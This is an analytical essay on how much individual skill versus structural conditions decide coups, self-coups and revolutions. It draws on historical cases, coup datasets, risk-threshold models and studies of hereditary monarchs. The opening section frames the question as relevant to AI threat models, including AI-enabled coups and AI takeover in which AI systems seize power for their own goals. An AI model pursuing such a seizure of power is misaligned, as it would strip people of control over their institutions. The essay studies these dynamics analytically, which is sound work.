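# How much individual skill and structural conditions each decide attempts to seize power

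## What does it mean to say that skill or structure decides a seizure of power?

People seize power when they take control of a state without a right to that control under its rules. Seizures of power have ranged from overnight takeovers by soldiers to takeovers by presidents over several years. For about two centuries, historians, philosophers and, later, political scientists have argued about how much the success of these attempts depends on the ability of the people who make them and how much on the circumstances they face.

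Whether skill or structure decides a seizure of power affects where to look for danger. If skill decides, a planner much more capable than any so far would be dangerous almost anywhere, in a settled democracy as much as in a collapsing state. If structure decides, the danger depends on what other people give the planner, such as an office, troops or access to important systems. Researchers disagree in the same way about how much power intelligence alone would bring an AI system. In that debate they write threat models, which are explicit accounts of who could cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. Some describe an AI-enabled coup, in which a person or small group relies on advanced AI to seize power. Others describe an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for their own goals. Nearly all the evidence on why attempts to seize power succeed comes from attempts by humans,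 so those are the place to start.

### Kinds of attempt, and what might decide them

A coup is an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive. Chile's armed forces carried one out in 1973, when they overthrew President Salvador Allende. In a self-coup, a leader already in office breaks the law to stay there or to escape the limits on the office. The constitution barred Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, the elected president of France, from a second term, so in December 1851 he sent troops to close the parliament. In autocratic consolidation, which is usually slower, a ruler frees himself from the allies and institutions that could remove him, as Stalin did with the other leaders of the Soviet Communist Party in the years after 1924. A revolution overthrows a regime through mass mobilisation from outside the state, as when strikes and street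 protests brought down the shah of Iran in 1979.

Some events fit two of these descriptions. Writers have called the Bolshevik seizure of power under Lenin in October 1917 both a coup and a revolution, and their choice of label tends to go with a theory of why it succeeded.

Skill here means the qualities a person or group brings to an attempt, such as planning ability, discipline and persuasiveness. Structural conditions are features of the setting that one actor cannot change quickly, such as institutions, the economy, divisions in the army and the strength of the regime. One example is counterbalancing, in which a ruler divides the armed forces into rival bodies so that none can seize the state alone. This changes the conditions for every later plotter.

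Position is the office, rank or access that an actor already holds when the attempt begins. It needs a separate heading because it is easy to mistake for skill. If a general persuades ten colonels to join a plot, they may have joined because the general is very persuasive or simply because of the general's rank. Skill may have helped the general win that rank, but once the attempt starts, the rank would help anyone who held it.

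A failed coup in Japan shows how much a person's position can matter. In February 1936 a group of junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers killed several political and military leaders and occupied much of central Tokyo. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) reports that the army's leadership was split on the first day, and some undecided officers had begun to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down and told his generals that he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if they did not act. His intervention decided the outcome, although the suppression took three days. He did not need to be especially persuasive, because even the rebels regarded his authority as divine, and the same words from a cabinet minister would have had little effect.

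Pure cases of skill beating position are harder to find. Orbach's review of a book on coups by the political scientist Naunihal Singh also covers the attempt by senior Soviet officials to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991. The plotters commanded far more force than their opponents around Boris Yeltsin. But Yeltsin's side handled the media better, spread the belief that officers and soldiers were deserting the plot, and so unnerved the plotters that they called off their attack on the parliament. Persuasion seems to have prevailed over force here, though Yeltsin was also the elected president of the Russian republic, and it is hard to say how many people would have listened to an equally eloquent man without that office.

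Singh explains both kinds of case by treating a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice is the one he expects most others to make. Officers do not want to be on the losing side, so they try to guess what other officers will do. A plotter therefore gains from making his victory seem to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that others know it, and so on. High rank and a talent for propaganda both help with that, which is one reason their effects are so difficult to separate.

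### Great men and their substitutes

The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle (1840) made the most extreme case for the individual in his lectures. In *The Great Man Theory of History*, he held that the history of the world is fundamentally the history of great men, and that everything accomplished in it is the outward result of their thoughts. He dismissed critics who explained Martin Luther as a product of his time.

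Friedrich Engels, who with Karl Marx developed the theory that economic conditions ultimately drive history, took the opposite view. In *Engels to Borgius*, a letter of January 1894, he granted that it was pure accident that Napoleon was the man who became France's military dictator. But he argued that war had exhausted the French Republic and made a dictator necessary, and that without Napoleon "another would have filled the place". As proof, he said that such a man had always appeared once he became necessary, and named Caesar, Augustus and Cromwell.

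Engels's list is poor proof because it contains only occasions when somebody did appear. An age that needed a Cromwell and got none would add no name to it. Carlyle had objected half a century earlier that some times had called loudly for their great man and gone to ruin because he was not there. Engels also claims less than he seems to. He writes that the substitute will be "good or bad" and will be found "in the long run". That could be true even if skill decides which of five ambitious generals becomes dictator, and in which year. Engels therefore leaves to accident what someone would need to know to predict whether a particular plot will succeed.

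Marx himself made the milder claim that people make their own history, but in conditions they inherit and do not choose. Moore (2024), in a review of *Personality and Power*, finds this idea behind the historian Ian Kershaw's recent essays on twelve European leaders of the twentieth century. Hardly anyone disagrees with it, so it does not settle much, including how much the conditions limit what people can do.

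The novelist Leo Tolstoy thought structural conditions constrain leaders completely. In *War and Peace*, he argues that Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812 had many causes, and that the more of them one finds, the smaller each looks beside the event. Napoleon's refusal to withdraw his troops was one cause, but so was each French corporal's willingness to serve a second term, because there would have been no army if enough corporals had refused. Tolstoy concludes that a king is "history's slave" and that great men are only labels that give events their names.

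Tolstoy is right that Napoleon's orders depended on the consent of the men who carried the guns. Modern work on coups makes a similar point, that the outcome depends on whether soldiers obey. But his conclusion does not follow. If an event needs every one of its causes, removing any one would prevent it, which makes each cause more important, not less. By Tolstoy's own account, it would have taken a thousand or more soldiers refusing to serve to prevent the invasion. Napoleon's position meant he could have stopped it alone.

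### Is there a technique?

In 1931 the Italian writer Curzio Malaparte applied the general debate about great men to coups, arguing that seizing a state is a technical problem that anyone who knows the technique can solve in almost any country. In *Wolfgang Kapp*, a chapter of his book on the subject, he says that Leon Trotsky, who organised the Bolshevik rising of October 1917, ignored Russia's special situation and would have used the same tactics in a different one. He thought that much of Europe was ripe for revolution in 1919 and 1920 and its governments were feeble, but that the revolutionaries failed because they did not know the modern method.

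Trotsky (1932), by then in exile, answered him in *In Defence Of October*, a speech to social-democratic students in Copenhagen that November. He asked why successful revolutions are so rare if a few technical recipes are enough. He accepted that skill mattered, and said the revolution could not have succeeded without a party able to judge events and win the confidence of the masses. But he said no recipe could have produced it if Russia had not already "carried it within its body", and he compared the party to an obstetrician who has to perform a Caesarean.

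Malaparte explained this rarity by saying that few plotters have known the technique, so rarity alone does not refute him. A more serious difficulty is that his examples of plotters who failed in favourable conditions for lack of technique are evidence only that such conditions are not enough. To show that technique is enough, as he claims, he would need plotters who succeeded in unfavourable conditions because they had it. Russia in 1917 is not such a case, because its army was worn out by war and peasants were in revolt across most of the country.

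Malaparte's account of the Kapp Putsch also weakens his argument. In March 1920 troops under General von Lüttwitz took Berlin almost without a fight and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a senior official, as chancellor. Gustav Bauer's government fled and called on the workers to strike. Within a day Berlin had lost its transport, its light and much of its civil service, and on 17 March Kapp gave up. Malaparte blames Kapp for a technical mistake, the failure to seize the main power plants and railway stations. But he also remarks that no force could have driven so many people back to work. Without staff, a captured power station would have been of little use. Kapp was beaten by a large labour movement willing to stop work and by clerks who refused to take his orders, and he could have changed neither in five days.

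### Greenstein's two tests

Arguments of this kind go unresolved because "did he matter?" contains more than one question. In *The Impact of Personality on Politics*, the American political scientist Fred Greenstein (1967) distinguishes whether an action was dispensable from whether the actor was. An action was dispensable if the outcome would have been the same without it, and an actor was dispensable if another person in the same place would have acted the same way. Greenstein adds that "actor" here strictly means the actor's personal characteristics, since somebody has to be there to act.

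Bauer's call for a strike is an example. If Malaparte's account is right, the call passes the first test, because Kapp could have handled an armed counter-attack far more easily. It also passes the second, since Malaparte suggests that the liberal politician Gustav Stresemann, in Bauer's position, would have thought such an appeal most improper. On this account, the call changed the outcome and it took a particular sort of person to make it, so Bauer's office and the strength of German labour don't fully explain what happened.

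This fits poorly with the rest of Malaparte's theory. Trotsky quotes him as saying that the October rising would have succeeded just as well if the French statesman Raymond Poincaré, rather than Alexander Kerensky, had headed the Russian government it overthrew. In Greenstein's terms, Malaparte treats the defender as replaceable in Russia but not in Germany.

Both tests concern events that did not happen, so knowing who won is not enough to answer them. Greenstein warns that nobody can show a situation was open to change merely by pointing to a person who changed it. Likewise, if the proof of a plotter's skill is that the plot worked, then skill will explain every success and no failure. Even Carlyle noticed that great men grow "tenfold greater" once they are dead. A fair test needs a measure of skill that does not depend on the result, and enough cases to compare.

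### Chances, odds and odds ratios

Comparisons across many cases usually use probabilities or odds. The probability of success is the share of attempts that succeed in the long run. The odds of success are that probability divided by the probability of failure.

Suppose that generals lead 100 coups and succeed in 60, while junior officers lead another 100 and succeed in 40. The generals' odds of success are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The junior officers' odds are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. The odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. Here, dividing the generals' odds by the junior officers' gives 2.25. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two groups succeeded at the same rate.

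Generals are 1.5 times as likely to succeed, 60% against 40%, even though the odds ratio is 2.25. The ratio's effect on the chance of success also depends on the starting point. It raises a 5% chance to about 11% and a 90% chance to about 95%. Statistical studies of coups often report odds ratios because the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes produces them. A reader who mistakes them for ratios of probability will overrate the effect, sometimes by a lot.

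The ratio also doesn't show why the groups differ. Rank may help, generals may be more able, or they may act only when a government is already close to falling. The last possibility is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because people tend to make only the attempts they judge worth the risk.

### Why there may be no fixed shares

How skill and conditions combine determines whether a statement such as "success is 30% skill and 70% conditions" can be true.

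In a simple model, an attempt needs both skill and the right setting to succeed. Let *s* be the chance that the plotters do their own part well, and *c* the chance that the setting allows a well-executed attempt to succeed. If the two are independent, the chance of success is *s* × *c*. Suppose *s* is 0.4 for weak plotters and 0.8 for strong ones, and *c* is 0.1 in a hostile setting and 0.9 in a favourable one. In a second model, either skill or setting is enough, so an attempt fails only if both fail, and the chance of success is 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*).

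| Model | Setting | Weak plotters | Strong plotters | Gain from skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | Hostile | 4% | 8% | 4 points |
| Both needed | Favourable | 36% | 72% | 36 points |
| Either enough | Hostile | 46% | 82% | 36 points |
| Either enough | Favourable | 94% | 98% | 4 points |

In the first model, skill doubles the chance of success everywhere, but in a hostile setting that adds only four percentage points. Trotsky's theory resembles this model. In the second model, skill adds the most where conditions are worst. Malaparte's theory resembles this one, and the fear that a brilliant planner would be dangerous anywhere also assumes something like it.

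In the first model, credit can't be divided uniquely between skill and conditions, because the effect of each depends on the other. Going from weak plotters in a hostile setting to strong plotters in a favourable one raises the chance of success from 4% to 72%, a gain of 68 points. If the plotters improve first, skill adds 4 points and conditions add the other 64. If the setting improves first, conditions add 32 points and skill adds 36. Skill's share of the gain is therefore 6% or 53%, depending on the order, and the model provides no basis for choosing one order over the other.

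Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and does give a single figure for skill's share, 24% in this example. But that figure depends on which cases are chosen. If the hostile setting had a *c* of 0.01 instead of 0.1, skill's share would fall to 13%, even with the same plotters. If every state were equally fragile, all the variation in success would come from differences between plotters.

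The real relation is surely messier than either model, but there is some evidence that the effect of ability depends on the setting. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer study European monarchs between about 1000 and 1800 using a natural experiment, in which chance determines who is exposed to a cause. Abler rulers enlarged their states where their power was largely unchecked, but ability made almost no difference where parliaments constrained them. Because the study concerns governing rather than seizing power, it supports the general idea of an interaction more than any particular number. The attempted coup in Turkey in 2016 also suggests that the effect of skill depends on the setting. The rebels occupied a major television station and broadcast to the nation, a standard tactic that has worked for other plotters. President Erdoğan responded over a mobile phone, and crowds surrounded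 the tanks. Orbach notes that in a country with so many other channels, capturing one station could no longer make victory look certain.

Both models also treat the setting as fixed while the plotters act. Greenstein objects that a skilled actor can make the surroundings more or less stable, so measuring conditions at a single moment understates what individuals do. For example, a plotter can spend years placing friends in command of the right regiments, and the divided army will then look like a structural condition. Plotters can also wait for better conditions without changing anything themselves. If able plotters do wait, most of their recorded attempts will be in favourable settings, and a simple comparison may then overstate the effect of the setting, because some of the success was due to the plotters' judgement.

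## Why do about half of all coups succeed, and what does that rate hide about skill?

Researchers have recorded nearly 500 coup attempts since 1950, and about half of them succeeded. Plotters choose when to act, and this selection effect can make skilled and unskilled plotters succeed equally often even where skill matters a great deal. A success rate of about half therefore doesn't show that planning counts for little.

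### The counts

Much of the statistical work on coups uses a list introduced in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011). Powell and Thyne compiled it from fourteen earlier lists and still update it. They include attempts by civilian members of the state elite as well as by soldiers, and call an attempt successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days.

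Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, checked that list against other records to build a dataset called Coup Agency and Mechanisms. They count only attempts by officers of the regular armed forces, and an attempt must hold power for ten days to count as a success. They removed 34 of Powell and Thyne's events, some because the soldiers were rebelling against their commanders and not trying to take over the government, and added 37 others. Their success rate was almost the same as Powell and Thyne's.

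They also compare their totals with those of Singh, De Bruin, Marshall and Marshall, and the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a global registry at the University of Illinois.

| Dataset | Years | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
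| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 51% |
| Cline Center, military coups | 1946–2005 | 511 | 227 | 44% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |

Marshall and Marshall's rate is the lowest mainly because they list 320 failures, against 240 in Powell and Thyne's data. Successful coups are hard to miss because the government changes, but a failed attempt may leave little evidence beyond the government's claim that it happened. The true success rate is therefore less certain than the cluster of estimates around 50% suggests. The Cline Center's registry, since extended to early 2026, now lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts, a success rate of 54%.

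A recent case in Niger shows how much the count of coup attempts depends on labels. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to General Abdourahamane Tchiani, the military ruler since 2023. The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) reports that, according to state media, "hundreds of disaffected soldiers" attacked the airbase and loyal troops took hours to retake it. That headline describes a mutiny, while allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) treats the same fighting as an apparent attempt to seize power. Powell and Thyne tentatively listed it as a coup attempt that day. They have announced substantial revisions to their list, so their totals may soon change.

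### Plots that nobody launched

These counts include a plot only once somebody acts on it openly. In September 2024, authorities in Benin detained a former sports minister and a businessman for allegedly plotting against President Patrice Talon, according to the Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn't a Bug*. Nobody had acted openly, so a list of attempts would leave the case out.

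The Cline Center has separately counted 281 conspiracies. If each one counts as a failure, the success rate falls from 54% to 41%. This count still leaves out plots that governments never discovered and plots that the plotters quietly gave up. It may also include a few that governments invented to justify jailing their rivals.

Whether to count conspiracies also matters in research. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) fits a mathematical model of coups to the Cline Center's data for 1950 to 2021. In the 839 country-years with a coup event, it classes 198 events as conspiratorial, and all of them failed. The success rate is 45% with them and 59% without. Baker and colleagues treat them as attacks that hardly anyone joined. But the unbroken run of failures suggests that most were plots the police broke up beforehand. If so, they are not evidence of how small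 coups fare once they start.

### The point at which plotters move

A simple calculation shows how choice could hold the rate near one half. Suppose success would bring the plotters a gain *G*, failure would cost them *L*, and doing nothing would leave them as they are. If their chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* to them on average. They break even when *pG* = (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to:

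*p* = *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If the gain from success equals the loss from failure, the plotters need at least a 50% chance of success. They need at least 75% if the loss is three times the gain, and at least 25% if the gain is three times the loss. Baker and colleagues derive the same expression for each person deciding whether to join a coup.

*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) adds timing to the explanation, with a model in which a core group of plotters acts as soon as its chance of success justifies the risk. If that threshold is 50%, plotters facing a slowly weakening regime wait while their chance rises from 20% to 40%, then act at 50% rather than holding out for 80%. Every recorded attempt then has a chance of success near 50%, so about half succeed. If governments become harder to overthrow, fewer plotters reach the threshold, so coups become rarer without becoming less successful.

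Capozza concludes that the success rate measures how plotters balance risk and reward, and provides no information about the regimes they attack. This fits the broad trend that Baker and colleagues find, in which attempts have declined modestly in recent decades and the success rate has been fairly stable. Quartz's *Coups d'etat have become less common but more successful*, published after the failed coup in Turkey in 2016, argues instead that the success rate has risen. Data from a short period can't settle the disagreement. In a decade with 40 attempts, chance alone would typically move the rate by about eight percentage points, so only a large or lasting change would stand out.

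Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Capozza argues that because the winners purge the losers, undecided members of the elite have a reason to strike early. If they expect to lose *D* by staying put, they will accept any chance of success above (*L* − *D*)/(*G* + *L*). With *G* and *L* equal and *D* half as large, that is only 25%. A general who expects to be in prison by the end of the month may therefore launch a coup that a secure general would refuse. Generals in that position would have a poor record even if they were skilled, because desperation leads them to accept worse odds.

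### Abler plotters with the same success rate

Suppose, as in one of the models described earlier, that a coup needs both skill and the right setting. Able plotters execute their part well five times in six, and weaker plotters two times in three. Both groups want a 50% chance of success before they act. Able plotters have it once there is a 60% chance that the setting allows a well-executed coup to succeed, because five-sixths of 60% is 50%. Weaker plotters have to wait until the chance of such a setting is 75%.

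Now suppose there are 1,000 groups of each kind. Each group faces a regime that gradually weakens to a worst point and then recovers, and these worst points are spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

| | Able plotters | Weaker plotters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the setting must offer | 60% | 75% |
| Groups that launch a coup | 400 | 250 |
| Groups that succeed | 200 | 125 |
| Success rate of attempts | 50% | 50% |
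| Share of all groups that take power | 20% | 12.5% |

Skill produces 60% more successful coups here but doesn't raise the success rate, because able plotters also attack firmer regimes that weaker plotters would leave alone. Someone who studied only the attempts would therefore conclude that ability made no difference.

The success rates are equal only if the setting changes slowly. Suppose a lost war raises the chance offered by the setting from 30% to 90% overnight. Before the defeat, able plotters had a 25% chance of success and weaker ones 20%, so neither group acted. Afterwards their chances are 75% and 60%. Both groups launch coups immediately, and the able plotters succeed more often. Real coups presumably follow both slow decay and sudden shocks, so comparisons of success rates should show some of the effect of skill but understate it.

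A flat success rate is therefore weak evidence for or against the importance of skill. It does count against the idea that plotters ignore their chances, because stronger governments would then have lowered the success rate as well as the number of attempts. But it doesn't show whether coups became rarer because governments grew stronger, because office became less worth seizing, or because there were fewer capable plotters. A single threshold for all plotters also can't fully explain the pattern, since Albrecht and colleagues find that senior officers succeed much more often than other officers.

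### Do plotters know their chances?

The argument so far assumes that plotters judge their chances about right, but the success rate cannot confirm that they do. Plotters who want a 70% chance but overrate themselves by 20 points will move at a true 50%, just as well-informed plotters who want 50% would. It is also hard to see how anyone could measure *G* and *L*, which include power, money, prison and death. If only 30% of coups succeeded, a defender of the theory could say that the prize must be worth more than twice the loss. To test Capozza's reading of the rate, researchers would need separate evidence of what plotters stood to lose or what they believed beforehand.

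A single failed coup is weak evidence of poor judgment, because plotters who correctly put their chance of success at 50% still fail half the time. This applies even to the Soviet officials who moved against Gorbachev in 1991, who look foolish in hindsight.

Errors in judging the odds can lower the success rate of coups even when plotters underestimate their chances as often as they overestimate them. Suppose 300 groups have a 40% chance of success and another 100 have a 60% chance, and each group will launch a coup only if it thinks its chance is at least 50%. Each group's estimate is equally likely to be 20 points too high or 20 points too low. Only the half of each set that overestimates its chance will launch. These groups make 200 attempts and succeed in 90, or 45%, although on average they believed their chance was 65%. Plotters with perfect judgement would make only the 100 attempts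 that had a 60% chance, and would succeed in 60.

So better judgement raises the success rate and, in this example, reduces the number of governments that fall. Better execution, in the gradual case, leads to more coups without changing the success rate. Skill includes both, so a group that improved at both could end up with almost any record.

Plotters mostly have to estimate how other powerful people will behave, and researchers disagree about how many of those people matter. Capozza argues that influence in a coup comes from arms, command and closeness to the ruler, and that extra numbers add nothing. Yet in the data that Baker and colleagues use, 71 of the 82 coups with broad popular participation succeeded (87%), compared with 55% of those they class as neither popular nor conspiratorial. The two findings may be compatible, because people tend to join a coup once it looks likely to succeed,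 which would make broad participation partly a result of success.

Baker and colleagues also simulate giving potential participants more reliable information. The number of successful coups barely changes, from 173 to 173.4, while the number of popular coups that fail drops from three to about one, though three cases are very few. In their model, information affects who joins a coup but not whether anyone starts one, so the simulation provides little evidence about the judgement of the people who organise coups.

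### What predicts an attempt

If conditions influence the decision to launch a coup, they should help predict where and when people attempt one. Scholars have proposed about a hundred predictors, but many findings depend on which other factors the researcher included. In *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016) tested 66 of these predictors on monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. They ran more than three million regressions, trying each factor alongside different combinations of the others. They called a factor robust if more than 90% of the distribution of its estimated effects lay on the same side of zero.

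Most factors failed the test. Those that passed included slow economic growth, earlier coups, and signs of turmoil such as strikes, purges and government crises. Repression was also associated with more coups, while secure property rights and democratic neighbours were associated with fewer. Income per head and democracy, which earlier studies had used constantly, failed, and so did every characteristic of the armed forces tested, including counterbalancing. Gassebner and colleagues warn that a factor can fail such a strict test and still matter, and that the factors that passed are correlated with coups but not proven to cause them.

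*Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, a study of coups in autocracies, also links coup attempts to economic growth. It finds that a recession raises the probability of an attempt in the following year by 47%, while the level of income has only a weak effect. This is a relative increase, so a yearly risk of 8% would rise to about 12%.

The role of poverty is more disputed. Baker and colleagues do find fewer attempts in richer countries. Typical income was a little over 40% lower in country-years with a coup than in those without, but it was almost identical for failed and successful coups. We would expect this pattern if plotters consider a country's wealth before they act. Other conditions did differ between successful and failed coups. Successful coups struck regimes that had lasted 5.7 years on average, compared with 11.5 years for failed ones. The economy was shrinking by about 2% a year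 where coups succeeded and was roughly flat where they failed. On these raw averages, plotters' choices about when to act do not cancel out the effect of conditions on success, though the differences mostly fade once Baker and colleagues allow for several factors together.

Their explanation for the link with income is weaker. They report that wealth and democracy make a coup less attractive rather than making the regime harder to beat. But they assume in their model that plotters attempt a coup whenever the prize is worth having, however strong the regime is, so anything that deters plotters appears as a smaller prize. The model therefore can't be used to tell whether plotters in rich democracies lack a motive or expect to lose.

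Governments' choices distort the evidence on structure, much as plotters' choices distort the evidence on skill. Baker and colleagues estimate that regimes with more coup-proofing, the measures rulers take to protect themselves from their own armies, are weaker when a coup comes. They suggest that frightened rulers adopt such measures because they are already in danger.

The size of the ruling coalition also seems to matter. Selectorate theory explains politics by the number of supporters a leader needs to stay in office. *Coups* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* that extends the theory, argues that coups are likely when this coalition is small or intermediate in size, near the point where its members benefit least from belonging. Another condition is poor economic performance.

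Such findings help to identify countries at risk, but they are much less useful for predicting when a coup will happen. *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* describes forecasting models that master's students at the London School of Economics built from data on 150 countries between 1980 and 2024. Their strongest predictor was the military's influence in government, which was more than six times as important as the next. This need not contradict Gassebner and colleagues, who looked at features such as the army's size and budget. Military influence also partly measures position, since officers who already help to run a country are closer to seizing power. Growth, inflation and poverty were weak predictors on their own, which is harder to reconcile with the earlier results.

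For Burkina Faso in 2022, the students' model gave a high probability of a coup, because nine of the ten most similar past cases had been followed by one. It gave Haiti only about 0.3 in 2024, weeks before an event that the students count as a coup, though that was well above Haiti's usual level. The students publish no overall accuracy score, and a good one is hard to achieve because coups are rare. Suppose 80 of every 1,000 country-years contain a coup, and a model flags 80% of those years but also 10% of the quiet ones. It will raise 156 alarms, 92 of them false.

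None of these models measures how capable the would-be plotters are. When a fragile country goes years without a coup, the reason may be that nobody there could organise one, that able people judged their chances poor and waited, or that the model missed something about the regime.

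## How much difference does a leader make when chance decides who leads?

Leaders who gained or lost office by chance have made a large difference to their states, though mainly where no parliament or similar body could restrain them. The evidence comes from natural experiments involving kings, presidents and dictators. Most of it concerns how well people used power they already had. But it largely avoids the problem that able people choose when to act, which makes coups hard to compare.

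Ordinary comparisons of leaders can mislead. In *Leaders*, a lecture at MIT, Olken gives the example of presidents, who are more likely to lose elections when the economy is doing badly. Growth may then pick up under the new president simply because bad years tend to end. Rulers who took power by their own efforts are even harder to judge, because a rich and well-run state may produce able leaders as well as benefit from them. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would test the ability of many people and then assign them countries by lottery. Hereditary monarchy came close to this.

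### Kings chosen by birth

In most European monarchies the throne passed to the eldest son or the nearest relative, regardless of his ability. Ottinger and Voigtländer use this rule of succession to study 339 reigns in 13 states between the late tenth century and about 1800. They measure the rulers' ability with grades of several hundred monarchs published in 1913 by Frederick Adams Woods, who lectured in biology at MIT and based the grades on reference works and national histories. Woods rated 123 of the rulers in the study capable, 128 incapable and 88 neither.

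Woods also graded how each state fared during the reign, based on its finances, army, trade, public order, territory and prestige. Ottinger and Voigtländer add two outcomes that do not rely on his judgment: changes in the state's territory and in its urban population.

A standard deviation describes how far values typically lie from their average. On Woods's scale for ability, one standard deviation is a little less than the step from "neither" to "capable". States whose rulers were one standard deviation abler performed 0.62 standard deviations better. That could be true even if rulers made no difference, since historians may call a king able because his reign went well.

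To get around this, Ottinger and Voigtländer use differences in how inbred royal heirs were. The coefficient of inbreeding is the chance that a person's two copies of a gene came from the same ancestor. It is 6.25% for a child of first cousins, 12.5% for a child of an uncle and niece, and 25% for a child of siblings. A high coefficient makes harmful genetic disorders more likely and lowers mental ability on average. Europe's dynasties had intermarried for centuries, so the coefficient varied considerably among heirs, who had no control over it.

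Two kings of Spain show how much heirs could differ. The parents of Carlos II, who died in 1700, were uncle and niece, and earlier marriages between relatives raised his inbreeding coefficient further, to just over 25%. He did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain declined during his reign. Carlos III, who inherited the throne in 1759, was the son of distant cousins, and his coefficient was 3.9%, well below those of his recent predecessors. Trade and public finances improved during his reign.

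Economists call a variable like inbreeding an instrument. It shifts the thing they are interested in, here ability, and they assume that it affects the outcome in no other way. The calculation has three steps:

1. One standard deviation more inbreeding lowered a ruler's graded ability by 0.314 standard deviations.
2. The same increase in inbreeding lowered the state's performance by 0.253 standard deviations.
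3. If inbreeding harmed the state only by making the ruler less able, then one standard deviation of ability is worth 0.253 / 0.314, or about 0.8 standard deviations of performance.

The same division gives about 16% more territory and 14% more townspeople for each standard deviation of ability. These estimates use the 238 reigns with good enough family trees, or slightly over 200 for territory and towns.

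The effect is large. The rulers Woods called "capable" are about 2.3 standard deviations above those he called "incapable." If the effect is the same across the whole scale, a capable king would end his reign with about 44% more territory than an incapable one who started from the same position. The average reign lasted 19 years.

### Can the instrument bear the weight?

The conclusion depends on the assumption in the third step. Suppose a dynasty in trouble tended to marry within the family to hold its lands together. Its next king would be inbred and would also inherit a failing state, so researchers would wrongly blame his ability for problems that began before his reign.

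Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore repeat the analysis with only the "hidden" part of inbreeding, which came from marriages earlier than that of the ruler's parents. The estimates stay about the same for performance and rise slightly for territory. *Supplement to History's Masters* also reports that a state's past performance did not predict the ability of its next ruler. Ottinger and Voigtländer asked six historians of European monarchy whether royal families knew that inbreeding could harm their children, and none had seen evidence that they did. Families could also have passed over their least able sons, but the result holds among rulers known to be first-born sons.

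Inbreeding might also have harmed states through a ruler's health or temperament. The estimate hardly changes when Ottinger and Voigtländer adjust for height, strength, number of children and age at death, but some of these checks are crude. For example, they recorded a king as neither strong nor weak if they found nothing about his strength in the encyclopaedias. Temperament is harder to rule out, because more inbred rulers also scored worse on traits such as emotional stability. In an exploratory analysis, mental ability accounted for about three-quarters of inbreeding's effect on state performance, and temperament, tested separately, accounted for about a quarter.

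Woods's grades are the weakest part of the evidence because he judged both the rulers and their states himself, and he was a eugenicist with a theory to prove. But his theory was that marriages between successful royal families produced better rulers, so he had no reason to mark inbred kings down. A research assistant who regraded 171 of the rulers from encyclopaedias agreed with Woods on 98 and reached the opposite verdict on 20. When Ottinger and Voigtländer used new grades for both rulers and states, the simple association between ability and performance fell from 0.62 to 0.46.

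New grades can't fully solve the problem, because the writers of encyclopaedias also knew how each reign turned out. But one result doesn't use grades. One standard deviation more inbreeding went with a loss of about 5% of territory, and both figures come from records of families and borders. When Ottinger and Voigtländer shuffled the inbreeding figures among each state's rulers 1,000 times, only 2% of the shuffles produced a larger loss of territory. For the loss of townspeople, the figure was 11%, which is much less convincing. So the evidence that it mattered who inherited the throne doesn't depend on Woods's grades, but the claim that intelligence was the reason does.

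The harm also appears only among roughly the most inbred third of rulers. The results hold without the children of uncles and nieces, so they don't depend on a few extreme cases like Carlos II. But the study is mainly evidence about the damage done by poor rulers, and provides much less evidence about how far a brilliant ruler would outdo a competent one.

More capable rulers fought fewer foreign wars and were less likely to lose the battles they fought. Ottinger and Voigtländer infer that they were good at choosing wars they could win. They also kept better order and healthier finances, but towns already inside their borders grew no faster. Most of the gain in urban population came from acquiring territory that had towns. Much of the benefit of ability may therefore have come from judging when to attack, which is also a large part of a plotter's skill.

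### Kings with parliaments

Ottinger and Voigtländer then compare rulers who faced strong constraints with those who did not. They score the constraints on each state's ruler from 1 to 7 for every year, and count a ruler as constrained if the score averaged above 4 between ten and five years before the reign began. Among unconstrained rulers, one standard deviation more ability led to about 14% more territory. Among constrained rulers, the estimate was slightly negative but not statistically different from zero. England shows both patterns. Before 1600, the ability of its monarchs was correlated with the state's performance about as strongly as in France or Spain, but afterwards the correlation disappeared.

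This is the study's most important result for anyone interested in seizures of power, but it rests on few cases. Only about 5% of the reigns, roughly 15 to 17 kings and queens, count as constrained. Inbreeding is also a weak instrument for this comparison.

Using a second measure, how often parliaments met, Ottinger and Voigtländer find that the effect of ability on territory shrinks as meetings become more frequent, and reaches zero where parliament met in slightly more than half of all years. These records describe whole centuries rather than single reigns, but they cover many more rulers. Together, the two measures make it likely that parliaments reduced the effect of a monarch's ability, but they can't establish that the effect vanished.

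Ability may still have mattered to the state. If a parliament passed the work of government to a minister, the minister's ability may have counted for as much as the king's once had. Woods graded the people on the throne, so a capable minister under a weak king would not show up in the figures.

### Leaders who died in office

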